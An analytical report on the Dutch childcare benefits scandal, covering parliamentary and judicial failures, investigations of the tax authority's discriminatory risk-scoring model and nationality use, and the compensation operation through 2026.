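Members of parliament asked about the reclaims as early as 2009, after an article in the newspaper *de Volkskrant*. Ministers tended to answer that parents could go to court. In 2010 the education minister, André Rouvoet, dismissed a television report that parents had to repay everything when their agency came under suspicion, and said that parents could object and appeal.

Later that year parliament asked the government to recover the money from fraudulent agencies instead of from parents who had acted in good faith. The new minister, Henk Kamp, replied that parents could sue the agency themselves, although De Appelbloesem had by then been bankrupt for six months.

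In November 2014 Tjitske Siderius of the Socialist Party proposed an independent investigation. She noted that 36% of final childcare awards led to a full or partial reclaim, sometimes as high as €150,000. The Minister of Social Affairs, Lodewijk Asscher, advised against an investigation because the courts were already examining these cases. Parliament voted the proposal down.

In 2016 her party proposed that parents at De Parel, a childcare company whose owner had committed fraud, should repay only their own unpaid share. Wiebes had already answered that the law required the tax authority to reclaim the full benefit and that the Council of State had confirmed this. Parliament rejected this proposal too. When a member asked about the case again after the vote, Wiebes said he was not allowed to depart from the law.

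Many members of parliament heard little from the affected parents. Diederik Samsom, who led the Labour Party in parliament from 2012 to 2016, told the Tweede Kamer that people used to email him about matters as small as a crooked paving stone. But when he searched his old messages in 2019, he found none from parents in trouble over childcare benefit. Complaints about the fraud law in social security had reached members through local politicians, because municipalities helped to carry out that law, but childcare benefit had only a distant national office. Parliament also divided responsibility among separate committees for childcare, rent benefit, healthcare benefit and the tax authority.

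### Were the checks independent?

Several checks in a row are much safer than one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose an objections official, a district judge and an appeal judge each miss one error in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss fewer than one error in a hundred. But if they miss the same errors because they are reading the same incomplete file, one in five will go uncaught.

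Much of the evidence fits the second case. The office compiled the file for the objection and for both courts, and its representatives told the judges how repayment worked. The tax authority answered the regulator's first questions, and ministers relied on it for what they told parliament.

But a shared file cannot explain the decisions of people who had the facts. Weekers knew how large the debts would be. The Rotterdam judges had described the consequences to their colleagues at the Council of State. Most members voted against the 2016 proposal on De Parel, even though its text stated that parents had to repay many times what they had failed to pay.

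The shared interpretation of the law probably did more damage. The office derived the rule, the Council of State approved it, and the office, the ministers and a majority in parliament then treated it as fixed. Even a complete file would not have helped a parent who really was €200 short. The Rotterdam judges interpreted the law independently, but a higher court could overrule them, so this helped only parents whose cases the office did not appeal.

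The checks that worked avoided one or both of these problems. In the March 2017 case, the judges had to decide whether the office had stopped a benefit in the proper way, which they could do without giving up the all-or-nothing rule. The regulator made progress once it examined the systems itself. Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, a mother with a large benefit debt, told the Tweede Kamer about a judge who believed her, put her in touch with an administrator for her finances and urged her to find other parents. The seizures stopped once she was under administration, which protected her family from the consequences of a reclaim but did not help other families.

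### How the case came out

Eva González Pérez, the lawyer for the CAF 11 parents, brought together files that the office had treated separately. Her complaints led to the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation. In July 2017, Omtzigt, a Christian Democrat whose party soon joined the government, began asking written questions about the March ruling.

In March 2018 the television programme *Nieuwsuur* reported, with González Pérez as a guest, that the tax authority had withheld documents in a court case. Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party sent the government fifteen questions, including whether the tax authority used algorithms that could get people into trouble through a wrong risk assessment. Omtzigt sent twelve more the next day.

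Parliament received slow and often incomplete answers. When members asked about the intent or gross negligence label in 2018, State Secretary Menno Snel did not answer all their questions specifically. That summer he let them read eight internal documents on CAF 11, but only in confidence, arguing that such documents should not become a subject of political debate. In September, the journalist Jan Kleinnijenhuis reported in *Trouw* that the tax authority was still withholding information from the courts. Snel admitted in October that poor record-keeping had left parents, parliament and himself badly informed.

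The official account of CAF 11 proved wrong in May 2019. Kleinnijenhuis and Pieter Klein of RTL Nieuws asked the ministry whether there had been any fraud at the childminding agency, and when and from whom it had received the signals. The journalists' questions forced officials to go back to the documents and draw up a chronology instead of repeating earlier answers. According to the Tweede Kamer, the officials discovered that, contrary to the tax authority's claim, the municipal health service had not sent warnings about the agency in 2013, and that parliament had received incorrect information.

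In June 2019, Snel acknowledged serious mistakes and met some of the parents. In July he apologised to them and conceded that many more families might be affected. Because he could not say how many, the Socialist Party had opened a hotline, and in August it handed him a collection of complaints, several of them about the intent or gross negligence label. In November an advisory committee that the government had set up in May concluded that the office had assumed from the start that the CAF 11 parents were fraudsters. Nineteen parents asked for their files that month and eventually received them with text blacked out. Leijten requested another debate on 11 December. Snel resigned on 18 December, during a debate in parliament.

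## What investigators found about discrimination and the model's share of the harm, 2019–2024

The privacy regulator (AP) had been questioning the Benefits office's staff about nationality since April 2019 when Menno Snel resigned that December. Over the next four years, the AP, Amnesty International, the ministry, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the consultancy PwC and a parliamentary inquiry looked into discrimination by the office or into the risk model. They used different data and applied different laws. The first figures on who the model selected came out in late 2021, and a full count of what happened to those people followed only in January 2024.

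### The regulator's findings and the fine

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), examined whether the office had needed nationality data for its public task and had used them fairly. In July 2020 it concluded that the office had broken privacy law in three ways, two of them discriminatory. The periods below are those for which the AP later imposed fines.

| Use of nationality | Period (at least) | Unlawful | Discriminatory |
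|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping Dutch citizens' second nationalities in the benefits system | January 2016 to June 2020 | Yes | Not found |
| Citizenship indicator in the childcare model | March 2016 to October 2018 | Yes | Yes |
| Nationality in investigations of organised fraud | January 2016 to February 2019 | Yes | Yes |

A public body may use personal data only if its task requires the data and no less intrusive method would work. The AP found that the office could have used a less intrusive method when it built the model. To establish discrimination, the AP also had to consider whether the office had an objective justification for treating people differently based on nationality. It found the difference in treatment disproportionate to the aim of catching errors or fraud.

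The population register stopped adding second nationalities for Dutch citizens in January 2014, and the tax authority cleared them from its central system in July 2015. Copies remained in the benefits system until 30 June 2020 because the benefits office did not start deleting them until the summer of 2019.

The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined the Minister of Finance €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021) explained the amount to parliament on 7 December. The AP started from the maximum of its third fine category, €750,000, for each of three violations, then raised two of the fines to the maximum of the fourth category, €1 million, because of the discrimination. It also took into account that the tax authority had acted intentionally or negligently and had given the AP wrong information in 2017. The minister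 accepted the findings and did not contest the fine.

The AP did not count how many parents the office had selected because of their nationality, or how many of them lost money. It also examined only childcare benefit, although most of the people the model selected had applied for rent benefit, where the office used the citizenship indicator for longer.

### Amnesty's charge and the ministry's figures

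Amnesty International published *Xenophobic Machines* on 26 October 2021. *Xenophobic Machines* relied largely on documents that were already public, above all the AP's report, but went further than the AP by calling the selection racial profiling. Amnesty could show that the office had put citizenship into the model without a good reason. It had no data on how far the selected parents differed from the rest, because the ministry released its first figures a month later, when the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021) answered parliamentary questions prompted by Amnesty's report.

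Those figures compare the 1,000 highest childcare scores in one month of 2019 with all other claims. The ministry repeated them in its April 2022 study, *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*. The last column is calculated from the study's percentages.

| Characteristic | 1,000 highest scores | Other claims | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household income under €20,000 | 82.3% | 7.3% | 59 |
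| At least 200 hours of day care | 34.7% | 1.2% | 44 |
| Single | 86.9% | 14.0% | 41 |
| No Dutch nationality | 21.2% | 4.5% | 5.7 |
| More than 10 km from childcare | 3.8% | 0.9% | 4.3 |
| Lives in one of the four largest cities | 30.8% | 12.5% | 3.1 |
| At least three children in childcare | 12.0% | 6.2% | 2.1 |

Among the 1,000 highest scores, 869 belonged to single parents and 131 to couples, so the odds that a claim came from a single parent were 6.6 to 1. Among the other claims, the odds were 0.16 to 1. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of about 41. A ratio of 1 would mean the odds were the same in both groups.

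Low income and single parenthood set the high-scoring parents apart far more than nationality did. The selected childcare applicants earned €14,948 a year on average, compared with €38,485 for all recipients, and 23% of them had a partner, compared with 86%. These figures are for a month after staff had removed citizenship from the childcare model, but the averages for 2015 to 2019 are similar. Among those selected for rent benefit, household income averaged €8,971, compared with €16,036 for all recipients, and 31% had no Dutch nationality, compared with 7%.

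About 24,000 of the 92,000 reviews concerned people without Dutch nationality. If the model had selected them in proportion to their numbers, they would have accounted for fewer than 6,000. The excess of roughly 18,000 may not be due entirely to the citizenship indicator, because these applicants may also have been poorer or more often single.

The ministry attributed part of the pattern to the benefit itself. People on low incomes receive the largest amounts, so they risk the largest repayments. That is a fair reason to check their claims early, but it does not explain their high scores, because the software learned from whether earlier claims had been incorrect, not from how much money was at stake.

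The analysis left out 2013, used only one monthly run a year from 2015 on to describe the average recipient, and compared one characteristic at a time, so it could not show whether a Dutch parent and a foreign parent with the same income and household were equally likely to be selected. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) still concluded that the office should not have used the model in this form.

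### Checks, labels and register entries by origin

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), which rules on discrimination complaints, had received several dozen from parents. Parents' files showed that the office had checked a claim, but usually not why, so individual complainants had little chance of proving discrimination. The institute therefore examined everyone who received childcare benefit in 2014 (527,838 people) and in 2018 (664,036). It published the results in *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022).

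It counted people as being of foreign origin if they had a foreign nationality, had two nationalities or had migrated recently. The table shows what share of each group the office checked, labelled or registered.

| | Dutch origin, 2014 | Foreign origin, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2014 | Dutch origin, 2018 | Foreign origin, 2018 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk model | 0.33% | 2.69% | 8.39 | 0.16% | 0.91% | 5.74 |
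| High-amount check | 0.48% | 2.63% | 5.60 | 0.61% | 2.13% | 3.52 |
| CAF | 0.07% | 1.05% | 16.10 | – | – | – |
| Check before the final award | 10.37% | 16.56% | 1.72 | 17.82% | 21.17% | 1.24 |
| Any of these checks | 11.03% | 21.38% | 2.19 | 18.33% | 23.02% | 1.33 |
| Intent or gross negligence label | 0.48% | 3.25% | 6.99 | 0.05% | 0.27% | 5.08 |
| Entry in the FSV | 1.59% | 7.82% | 5.25 | 1.27% | 4.77% | 3.90 |

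For the check before the final award, the institute reported 1.6 and 1.19, which are ratios of the two percentages. The table gives odds ratios instead, so that the rows can be compared.

The model's ratio of 8.39 is high, but the ratio for the CAF, where officials chose whom to investigate, was almost twice as high. The CAF figure needs some caution because the team investigated whole childcare agencies, and a few agencies with many migrant customers could account for most of the gap.

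The high-amount check selected claims by size, without using nationality, yet parents of foreign origin had more than five times the odds of being selected that other parents had. A selection method can therefore produce a large gap without any information about origin, so much of the model's gap would probably have remained without the citizenship indicator.

In 2014 the model selected 1.43% of people with dual nationality and 0.43% of people without. The citizenship indicator can hardly have caused this difference, because most people with dual nationality would have been Dutch citizens, and it did not distinguish them from other Dutch citizens. Income, household type or the age of the citizen service number may have caused it.

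#### What the institute controlled for

The institute split its results by type of childcare, applicant's sex and number of children to see whether these explained the gap.

| Group, all checks combined | Odds ratio, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.19 | 1.33 |
| Childminder only | 2.77 | 1.69 |
| Day-care centre only | 2.09 | 1.39 |
| Both types of care | 1.75 | 1.34 |
| Men | 1.89 | 1.23 |
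| Women | 2.16 | 1.36 |
| Two children | 2.26 | 1.36 |
| More than two children | 2.29 | 1.59 |

The gap appears in every group, so none of these three characteristics accounts for it alone. But the institute did not control for income or having a partner, the characteristics on which the ministry had found some of the largest differences. It also broke the gap down by group only for all checks combined, most of which took place before the final award, so there is no adjusted figure for the model.

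An invented example shows how much income and household type could matter. Suppose a model selects 10% of single parents on low incomes and 0.1% of all other parents, whatever their origin. If 20% of parents of foreign origin and 4% of parents of Dutch origin are single and on low incomes, the model selects 2.1% of parents of foreign origin and 0.5% of parents of Dutch origin. Parents of foreign origin are then about four times as likely to be selected, although the model treats parents in the same circumstances identically.

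The figures for labels and the FSV also have weaknesses. Officials recorded the label in free text, so the institute had to search their notes and may have missed some labels or counted people who had none. An FSV entry could date from any year and be unrelated to childcare benefit. Neither problem seems likely to produce gaps this large in both years.

Some press coverage did not distinguish checks from accusations of fraud. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* opens by claiming that the tax authority "much more often accused ethnically diverse parents of fraud", but most of the people in the institute's count had only had their claim checked.

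#### The legal result

Under equal treatment law, unequal treatment is direct if an official treats someone differently because of their origin, and indirect if a rule that looks neutral particularly disadvantages one group. An organisation can justify indirect unequal treatment by showing that it had a legitimate aim and that its means were suitable, necessary and proportionate.

The institute found enough evidence to presume indirect unequal treatment on grounds of race, which in Dutch law includes descent. The AP, working under privacy law, had found discrimination by nationality only. *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, a short summary by the institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), explains that the institute's presumption reversed the burden of proof, so the tax authority had to show in each individual case that it had not discriminated.

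The first three rulings followed on 2 October 2023, and the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2024) summarised them for parliament. The institute found no direct discrimination and judged the criteria for selecting these parents for a check to be neutral and justified. It did find discrimination in the office's harsh corrections and reclaims after the check, which were unnecessary and disproportionate and fell more heavily on parents of foreign origin. These three rulings cannot settle every case, and they do not clear the citizenship indicator.

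The state secretaries had already gone further than the institute in May 2022, acknowledging institutional racism in the intensive supervision of benefits and taxes.

### How much of the harm passed through the model

In January 2024 the office published *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which covers every claim the model sent to a caseworker from 2014 to 2019.

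| | Childcare benefit | Rent benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Claims selected | 26,054 | 66,828 |
| Benefit stopped | 10,181 (39%) | 26,069 (39%) |
| Benefit lowered | 6,155 (24%) | 19,186 (29%) |
| Benefit unchanged | 7,866 (30%) | 17,380 (26%) |
| Benefit raised | 1,813 (7%) | 4,115 (6%) |
| Average change in the yearly amount | −€4,488 | −€896 |
| Objections | 1,619 | 2,117 |
| Appeals | 206 | 128 |
| Intent or gross negligence label afterwards | 3,085 (12%) | 612 (0.9%) |
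| People selected | 20,022 | 59,987 |
| Of whom recognised victims | 4,451 (22%) | 988 (1.6%) |

Stopping a benefit was not always unjust. A tenant whose home did not qualify for rent benefit had no right to it, and in 1,343 childcare reviews the parents stopped the benefit themselves. A reduction did not always create a debt either, because the office used the model before paying. A new applicant might lose €5,000 that the office had never paid out. That parent still had a childcare bill, but the office had nothing to reclaim.

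Other figures suggest that many benefits were stopped too hastily. In 6,699 childcare cases, caseworkers had sent a question letter but no reminder before the benefit stopped. Of the 26,054 reviews, 18,832 ended with a final award above zero and 7,222 did not. Since 10,181 benefits had been stopped, at least 2,959 of the affected parents still received something for the year. Some had probably been entitled to the months before the stop. Others may have proved their claim later.

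#### The share of recognised victims

The two groups of recognised victims total 5,439 people. The office's analysis gives no total for all recognised victims, which was still growing in January 2024. The model selected 18% of them if the total was 30,000, and 14% if it was 40,000. For childcare selections alone, the range is 11% to 15%. Both totals are illustrative, but for any total of about that size, the model did not select the large majority of victims.

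Even a precise percentage would not be the share of the harm that the model caused, for several reasons:

- The count includes parents whom the office harmed in some other way, for example through a CAF investigation or a check before the final award.
- Some parents were victims before the model selected them, since the debt from an unjust reclaim could itself raise their score.
- The compensation scheme was built around childcare benefit. The 988 people selected for rent benefit probably owe their recognition to something other than that review.
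- People selected for both benefits count twice, and the analysis leaves out 2013.
- Parents who never applied for compensation do not appear among the recognised victims at all.

The number also leaves out people whom the scores affected indirectly. PwC had traced scores to fraud investigations and address inspections, but had concluded that the high-amount check did not use them. The State Secretary corrected this in January 2024. From March to November 2019, the office had too few staff to review every childcare claim above €20,000, so it used the risk score to help decide which ones to review. The model may therefore have selected part of the comparison group in the December 2024 file study.

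#### The share of labels and checks

The estimate for the intent or gross negligence label is firmer because the total number of people who received it is roughly known. Of an estimated 25,000 to 35,000 people, 2,546 (7% to 10%) received the label after a review prompted by the model. The office counted every label that followed such a review, whatever the reason for the label, so the share caused by the reviews could be lower.

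The institute's rates also allow a rough estimate of how many parents each kind of check reached. If 4% of recipients had no Dutch nationality, as in the ministry's averages, the model selected about 3,200 childcare recipients in 2014, or about 5% of the roughly 65,000 reached by all the checks the institute examined. In 2018 it selected about 1,700 out of 126,000, or just over 1%. The other checks varied in thoroughness, and many may have involved little more than comparing records.

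The office also used another system, now known as *Hoog Risico 60+*, to pick out claims. It introduced this system in late 2012 to work through a backlog of final childcare awards. The system added up points under fixed rules, settled low-scoring claims automatically and sent high-scoring ones to staff. Its rules later inspired some of the risk model's indicators. The model's small share of checks does not include claims selected by this system, and nobody has calculated the share selected by all automated systems.

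### A discriminatory algorithm or a harsh law

Amnesty put the model and its use of nationality at the centre of its account. In his book *Zo hadden we het niet bedoeld* (2021), the journalist Jesse Frederik instead described a severe law, applied for years by politicians, officials and judges who mostly meant well. The parliamentary inquiry of 2024 came closer to Frederik's view. The Tweede Kamer's first conclusion was that wrong choices in designing, introducing, carrying out and amending legislation had laid the basis for much of the misery.

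The inquiry criticised the model for flaws such as poorly tested indicators and the confusion of error with fraud. These flaws concern who came under review, but they do not explain why a parent who owed €200 had to repay a whole year's benefit.

The two accounts are partly about different questions, as figures from this affair can show. At the 2014 rates, the model would select 269 of 10,000 parents of foreign origin and 33 of 10,000 parents of Dutch origin. Suppose that caseworkers find a fault in 63% of the claims from each group, and that every fault resembles the one in the Council of State's 2016 case, where the parent stood to lose €8,313 under the all-or-nothing rule but about €257 under a proportionate one.

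| | Foreign origin | Dutch origin |
|---|---|---|
| Parents selected | 269 | 33 |
| Parents with a fault | 169 | 21 |
| Total loss, all-or-nothing rule | €1,405,000 | €175,000 |
| Total loss, proportionate rule | €43,000 | €5,000 |

A proportionate rule removes 97% of the loss in both groups, but parents of foreign origin still lose about eight times as much as other parents. If the model instead selected 33 parents from each group, different families would lose money and the inequality would disappear, but 42 families would still lose €8,313 each because the rule sets that amount.

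The data support Amnesty's claims that the office used nationality unlawfully and disproportionately checked people of foreign origin and poor people. They do not show that the citizenship indicator caused most of that difference. They also do not support the claim, common in accounts abroad, that an algorithm wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The model picked about 20,000 people for a childcare review over six years, and caseworkers left the benefit unchanged or raised it in more than a third of those reviews.

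The contrast between the two benefits is the best evidence for the legal explanation. The same kind of model selected people for both, and caseworkers stopped or lowered the benefit at similar rates, but the label followed 12% of the childcare reviews and only 0.9% of the rent reviews. Childcare claims involved far larger sums, which the all-or-nothing rule could turn into debts big enough for the label to apply. Parents were also losing whole years of benefit before the model existed, which further supports this explanation.

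A harsh law does not explain why the office investigated and labelled parents of foreign origin so much more often. No statute required officials to retrieve the records of every Ghanaian applicant, or to stop the benefits of all the parents at one childminding agency before looking at their papers. Almost half of the recognised victims were born outside the Netherlands, according to Statistics Netherlands figures cited by the institute. Poverty may account for part of that, since parents on low incomes received the most benefit and so had the most to repay. But nobody has published an analysis that compares Dutch and foreign parents with the same income, household and amount of benefit, so the share that poverty does not explain is unknown.

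## Compensation since 2020

By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for compensation over childcare benefit, and the government's compensation body had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Palmen, 2026). Sandra Palmen, the lawyer whose 2017 warning the tax authority ignored, now runs the compensation operation as state secretary. Her staff have to work out what the Benefits office did in each applicant's case, often more than ten years ago. They rely mainly on the office's incomplete records and the parent's memory.

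### The €30,000 minimum and the full assessment

The compensation body decides in two rounds, a first check and a full assessment. A parent recognised in either gets at least €30,000. In the full assessment, a case handler goes through the office's systems year by year and records the parent's own account. The award includes compensation for material damage, set at 25% of the amount the parent lost, and for distress, set at €500 for every half-year from the first bad news about the benefit to the compensation body's decision.

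The parent in the Council of State's 2016 case stood to lose €8,313. If the trouble began in January 2014 and the decision came in January 2025, the two components would be €2,078 and €11,000. With the lost benefit added, the total would be about €21,400, so the parent would receive the €30,000 minimum. Most victims with a completed assessment (26,532 of 43,674) also received no more than €30,000. The average was €40,418, and 1,864 parents received more than €90,000.

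A flat sum spares families from having to document old losses. But a parent wronged over a few hundred euros gets €30,000, while a parent whom the compensation body does not recognise gets nothing, and the files often do not contain enough information to decide who should be recognised.

The compensation body turned down about 14,740 parents, a third of all recognised victims, at the first check and recognised them only in the full assessment. According to Palmen, the full assessment allows more time, more information and more room for the parent's story. The totals could mean that the first check missed many real victims, or that the full assessment accepted accounts that better records would have contradicted.

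An independent committee, the Commissie van Wijzen, advises on cases in which the compensation body intends to refuse compensation for one or more years. In 2025 it disagreed with just over 3% of these proposed refusals. It does not review proposed awards and so cannot catch wrongful payments, which is an understandable choice after a scandal about wrongful refusals.

Parents can also object. By the end of 2025 the compensation body had received 19,903 objections and dealt with 11,200. It closed almost half of these without a formal decision, for example because it had reached a settlement with the parent. Of the rest, it upheld 37% fully or partly. The total received includes 277 objections to refusals, made by people who had no children or had never received childcare benefit.

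The budget for the whole operation is approaching €12 billion, not all of it spent yet, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* (October 2026). That is roughly €270,000 per recognised victim. The awards described so far total about €1.8 billion (43,674 victims times the average award). The rest has to cover further damage, debts, payments to children and former partners, municipal support and the cost of running the operation.

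### Claims for further damage

Parents whose losses exceed their award can claim further damage, such as lost income or the forced sale of a home. At first a committee, the Commissie Werkelijke Schade, calculated each parent's loss individually. At that pace, the work would have taken at least another ten to twenty years, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's letter to parliament of 3 July, *Toeslagen* (2026). In January 2025 another committee, the Commissie Van Dam, advised the government to offer two simpler routes with the same fixed amounts for each kind of damage. The cabinet told the Tweede Kamer (2026) in March that it had adopted the advice.

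One route is through (Gelijk)waardig Herstel (SGH), a foundation that Princess Laurentien set up. Its trained volunteers listen to parents and write down their accounts, and SGH uses these to work out the damage. The other is MijnHerstel, a Ministry of Finance online portal where parents enter the damage they think they can claim. Both routes are meant to end in a settlement that the parent signs. The times in the table come from Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026), and the caseloads come from the July letter.

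| Route | How the amount is set | Time to an offer | Caseload, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGH | From the parent's story, using fixed amounts | About three months, in some regions after a wait | About 7,250 claims |
| MijnHerstel | From the parent's entries, using the same fixed amounts | As little as one month | About 2,300 registered, over 500 handled, about 75 settlements signed |
| Individual calculation | From evidence of the actual loss | Not known | Not yet open for claims |

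Four in five parents choose SGH, although it is slower. The ministry had hoped more would use the portal. Parents who got into trouble over forms and missing papers may prefer a person who listens, but this is a guess.

The cabinet wants every parent to have received financial compensation by the end of 2027. In September 2026 SGH was completing about 300 cases a month and needed to complete at least 675. At that required rate it would complete about 10,100 cases from October 2026 to December 2027, which at 300 a month would take until the middle of 2029. Palmen has set up a taskforce to speed up the work, but about 1,000 parents have registered with SGH and taken no further step. In *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, the member of parliament Moinat (2026) cited a *Trouw* report that parents were waiting 180 days before SGH took up their claim.

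In October the cabinet sent parliament a bill on another part of the recovery operation, the support that municipalities give victims. The bill sets out the steps and deadlines for this support and keeps it available until at least 2030 (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*). It also gives parents abroad the same conditions and deadlines as parents in the Netherlands.

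A separate team provides such help to about 1,700 parents living abroad, in 45 countries. The Dutch government can make Dutch creditors pause collecting debts for a year, but it cannot make foreign creditors do so. A parent's country of residence may also stop social support because of the compensation.

### A deadline without a penalty

If a Dutch public body misses a deadline for a decision, a court can normally set a new deadline and impose a penalty payment for each day the body exceeds it. In June 2026 the Council of State set this penalty at zero for late decisions on further damage. Two district courts continued to impose penalties, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede rechtbank gaat door met dwangsommen in toeslagenzaken* (2026).

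The Council of State (Raad van State) confirmed its position on 2 December. Its summary, *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen op aanvragen* (2026), reports that about 16,000 parents were waiting for a decision and that the Benefits office was working on 2,770 of these claims in mid-August. The ministry had put SGH's caseload alone at 7,250 in July, so the two counts probably use different definitions of an active case.

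The office could not tell the judges how long a claim usually takes. The court therefore applied the statutory two weeks, although it knows this is unrealistic, and ruled out penalties until 3 June 2027. It reasoned that a penalty cannot speed up an organisation that is unable to decide faster, and could even be counterproductive. If the office is late in deciding an *objection* about further damage, it gets 60 extra weeks and then owes €100 a day, up to €15,000.

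The court's reasoning is plausible, but it leaves parents with a right to a prompt decision that they cannot enforce. The district courts were again more protective of parents than the Council of State, as the Rotterdam judges had been over the all-or-nothing rule. This time the Council of State conceded that the district court had rightly pointed to the tension with effective legal protection, and it set a date to reconsider the matter.

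### Payments to parents who may not have been wronged

In June 2026 the newspaper *NRC* reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 compensated parents had received €30,000 or more without good reason. At the minimum award of €30,000, those payments would total €600 million. *NRC* relied on seven closely involved sources and on internal emails and memos, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

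The dispute is about whether the tax authority wrote to these parents before stopping their benefit. The compensation body had recognised them on the grounds that the authority had not, leaving them no chance to respond. Officials warned from the start that records showed the authority had sent many such letters. State secretaries kept the compensation body from using the records, which many people assumed to be incomplete. Early in 2026 government auditors confirmed that the records existed and found no reason to doubt their accuracy.

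Palmen called *NRC*'s account incorrect and incomplete. In the July letter, she argued that the records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how a parent answered. The compensation body also looked for several signs of bias, such as excessive requests for documents or a refusal over the slightest irregularity. A parent who had received the standard letter could still qualify on one of those grounds.

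Her argument has some support, because caseworkers often sent a question letter but skipped the required reminder, so a parent could receive a letter and still be treated unlawfully. But this does not show that *NRC*'s figure is too high. If the figure is right, the overlap between the model's selections and recognised victims is also a weaker measure of harm.

Palmen refuses to reassess the cases because the government promised at the start that it would not reopen a recognition, and because she expects that doing so would cause great unrest among parents. These are good reasons not to take money back, but weaker reasons not to estimate the error. Case handlers wrote down the parents' accounts, so reviewers could compare a random sample of them with the letter records without contacting any parent or changing any award. The resulting estimate would be rough, but better than relying on *NRC*'s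 estimate or having none.

In one case that reached court, the children of a mother recognised as a victim sued the state for damages, according to written questions by the member of parliament Ceulemans. The district court of Midden-Nederland concluded in June 2026 that, with today's knowledge, the family was not a victim. By then the family had received almost €700,000, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* (2026). In written answers on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's publication site, the ministry stressed that the state never reclaims compensation.

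The state uses the letter records in objections, appeals and civil cases, so families may have to face them if they ask for more than their award, but never if they accept it.

### Who has to prove what

The Benefits office used to take money from parents who could not produce a document. A compensation scheme that asks the same parents for documents will refuse some of them for the same reason, especially if the office lost the papers. If the scheme accepts every claim, it will pay people who were not wronged.

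Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people apply. The office wronged 60 of them, but surviving papers prove it for only 30. Of the 40 it did not wrong, 25 give a convincing account. Letter records would contradict 15 of these 25, but also 10 of the parents who were wronged.

| Rule | Wronged parents refused | Other people paid | Cost of paying them at €30,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents must prove the wrong | 30 | 0 | €0 |
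| The parent's account decides | 0 | 25 | €750,000 |
| The account decides unless letter records contradict it | 10 | 10 | €300,000 |

Using the records reduces mistaken payments but brings back some wrongful refusals. The government chose something close to the second rule for recognition. It had a reasonable case, since the state can bear a mistaken payment more easily than a family can bear a second wrongful refusal. That case weakens as the sums grow, and recognition also gives access to further compensation.

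The individual calculation, open since September 2026, is meant for parents whose damage exceeds the fixed amounts, for example because they lost a house or a business. These parents again bear the burden of proof. They have to show plausibly how much they lost and that the benefit reclaim caused it. Asking for evidence before paying large sums is sensible, but it means that the parents who were hit hardest have to prove the most.

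Proving that the affair caused a family's harm can take years. A court in Almelo ruled in 2023 that the state had acted unlawfully towards a couple from Nijverdal. Hart van Nederland's *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders* (2026) reported that independent experts linked the psychological harm suffered by the couple and their children to the affair only in September 2026. The couple's lawyer said it was the first time anyone had established such a link in a civil case.

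On 25 November 2026 the district court in The Hague held the state liable for damage suffered by one victim's children, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. The court found that the state could have foreseen that years of reclaiming the mother's benefit would harm the children, according to van Arendonk's *Rechter oordeelt* (2026). The interim judgment concerned only one family, so it does not establish what the state owes other children.

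The Council of State ruled the same day in the case of a woman who believed the office had wrongly given her the intent or gross negligence label. The office had refused her compensation because it found no trace of the label in its systems. She objected that she could not check this. At the court's request, staff came to the hearing to demonstrate how they search.

According to the Raad van State's *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie bij hersteloperatie* (2026), the office does not have to hand over the parent's entire debt collection file. If it refused a repayment plan for another reason, or applied a standard plan, it must supply the papers that show this. If it finds nothing, it must explain which systems it searched and how, and respond to what the parent has put forward, rather than only state that there was no label. In this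 case it has ten weeks to investigate and decide again.

The ruling does not accept the parent's account as proof, but it also does not require her to produce a document that only the office could have kept. If the same approach were applied more widely, letter records could count against a claim, provided the office explained what the records covered and the parent could respond. Each case would also take longer, and the operation is already behind schedule.

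A search can also miss documents stored elsewhere. The Ministry of Finance kept sensitive documents and personal data in a "data vault" that it had not shared with the parliamentary inquiry. An independent investigation is under way. Palmen told NPO Radio 1 that the compensation body uses the official systems to decide who is a victim, and that she wants parents to be told if the vault contains anything relevant to them.

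## Rules on human review and newer Dutch systems, 2020–2026

A caseworker decided on every claim that the risk model selected, but under European law a decision can still count as automated when a person is involved. The main rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if they have legal effects for someone or otherwise significantly affect them.

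Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their reliability. In *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) explains that whether a selection counts as profiling depends on its purpose. Officials are profiling if they select claims above a certain amount because they expect larger claims to be riskier, but not if they select the same claims because the law sets a different rate above that amount. By this standard, the Benefits office's "high benefit, high risk" procedure was profiling, even though it used no self-learning model.

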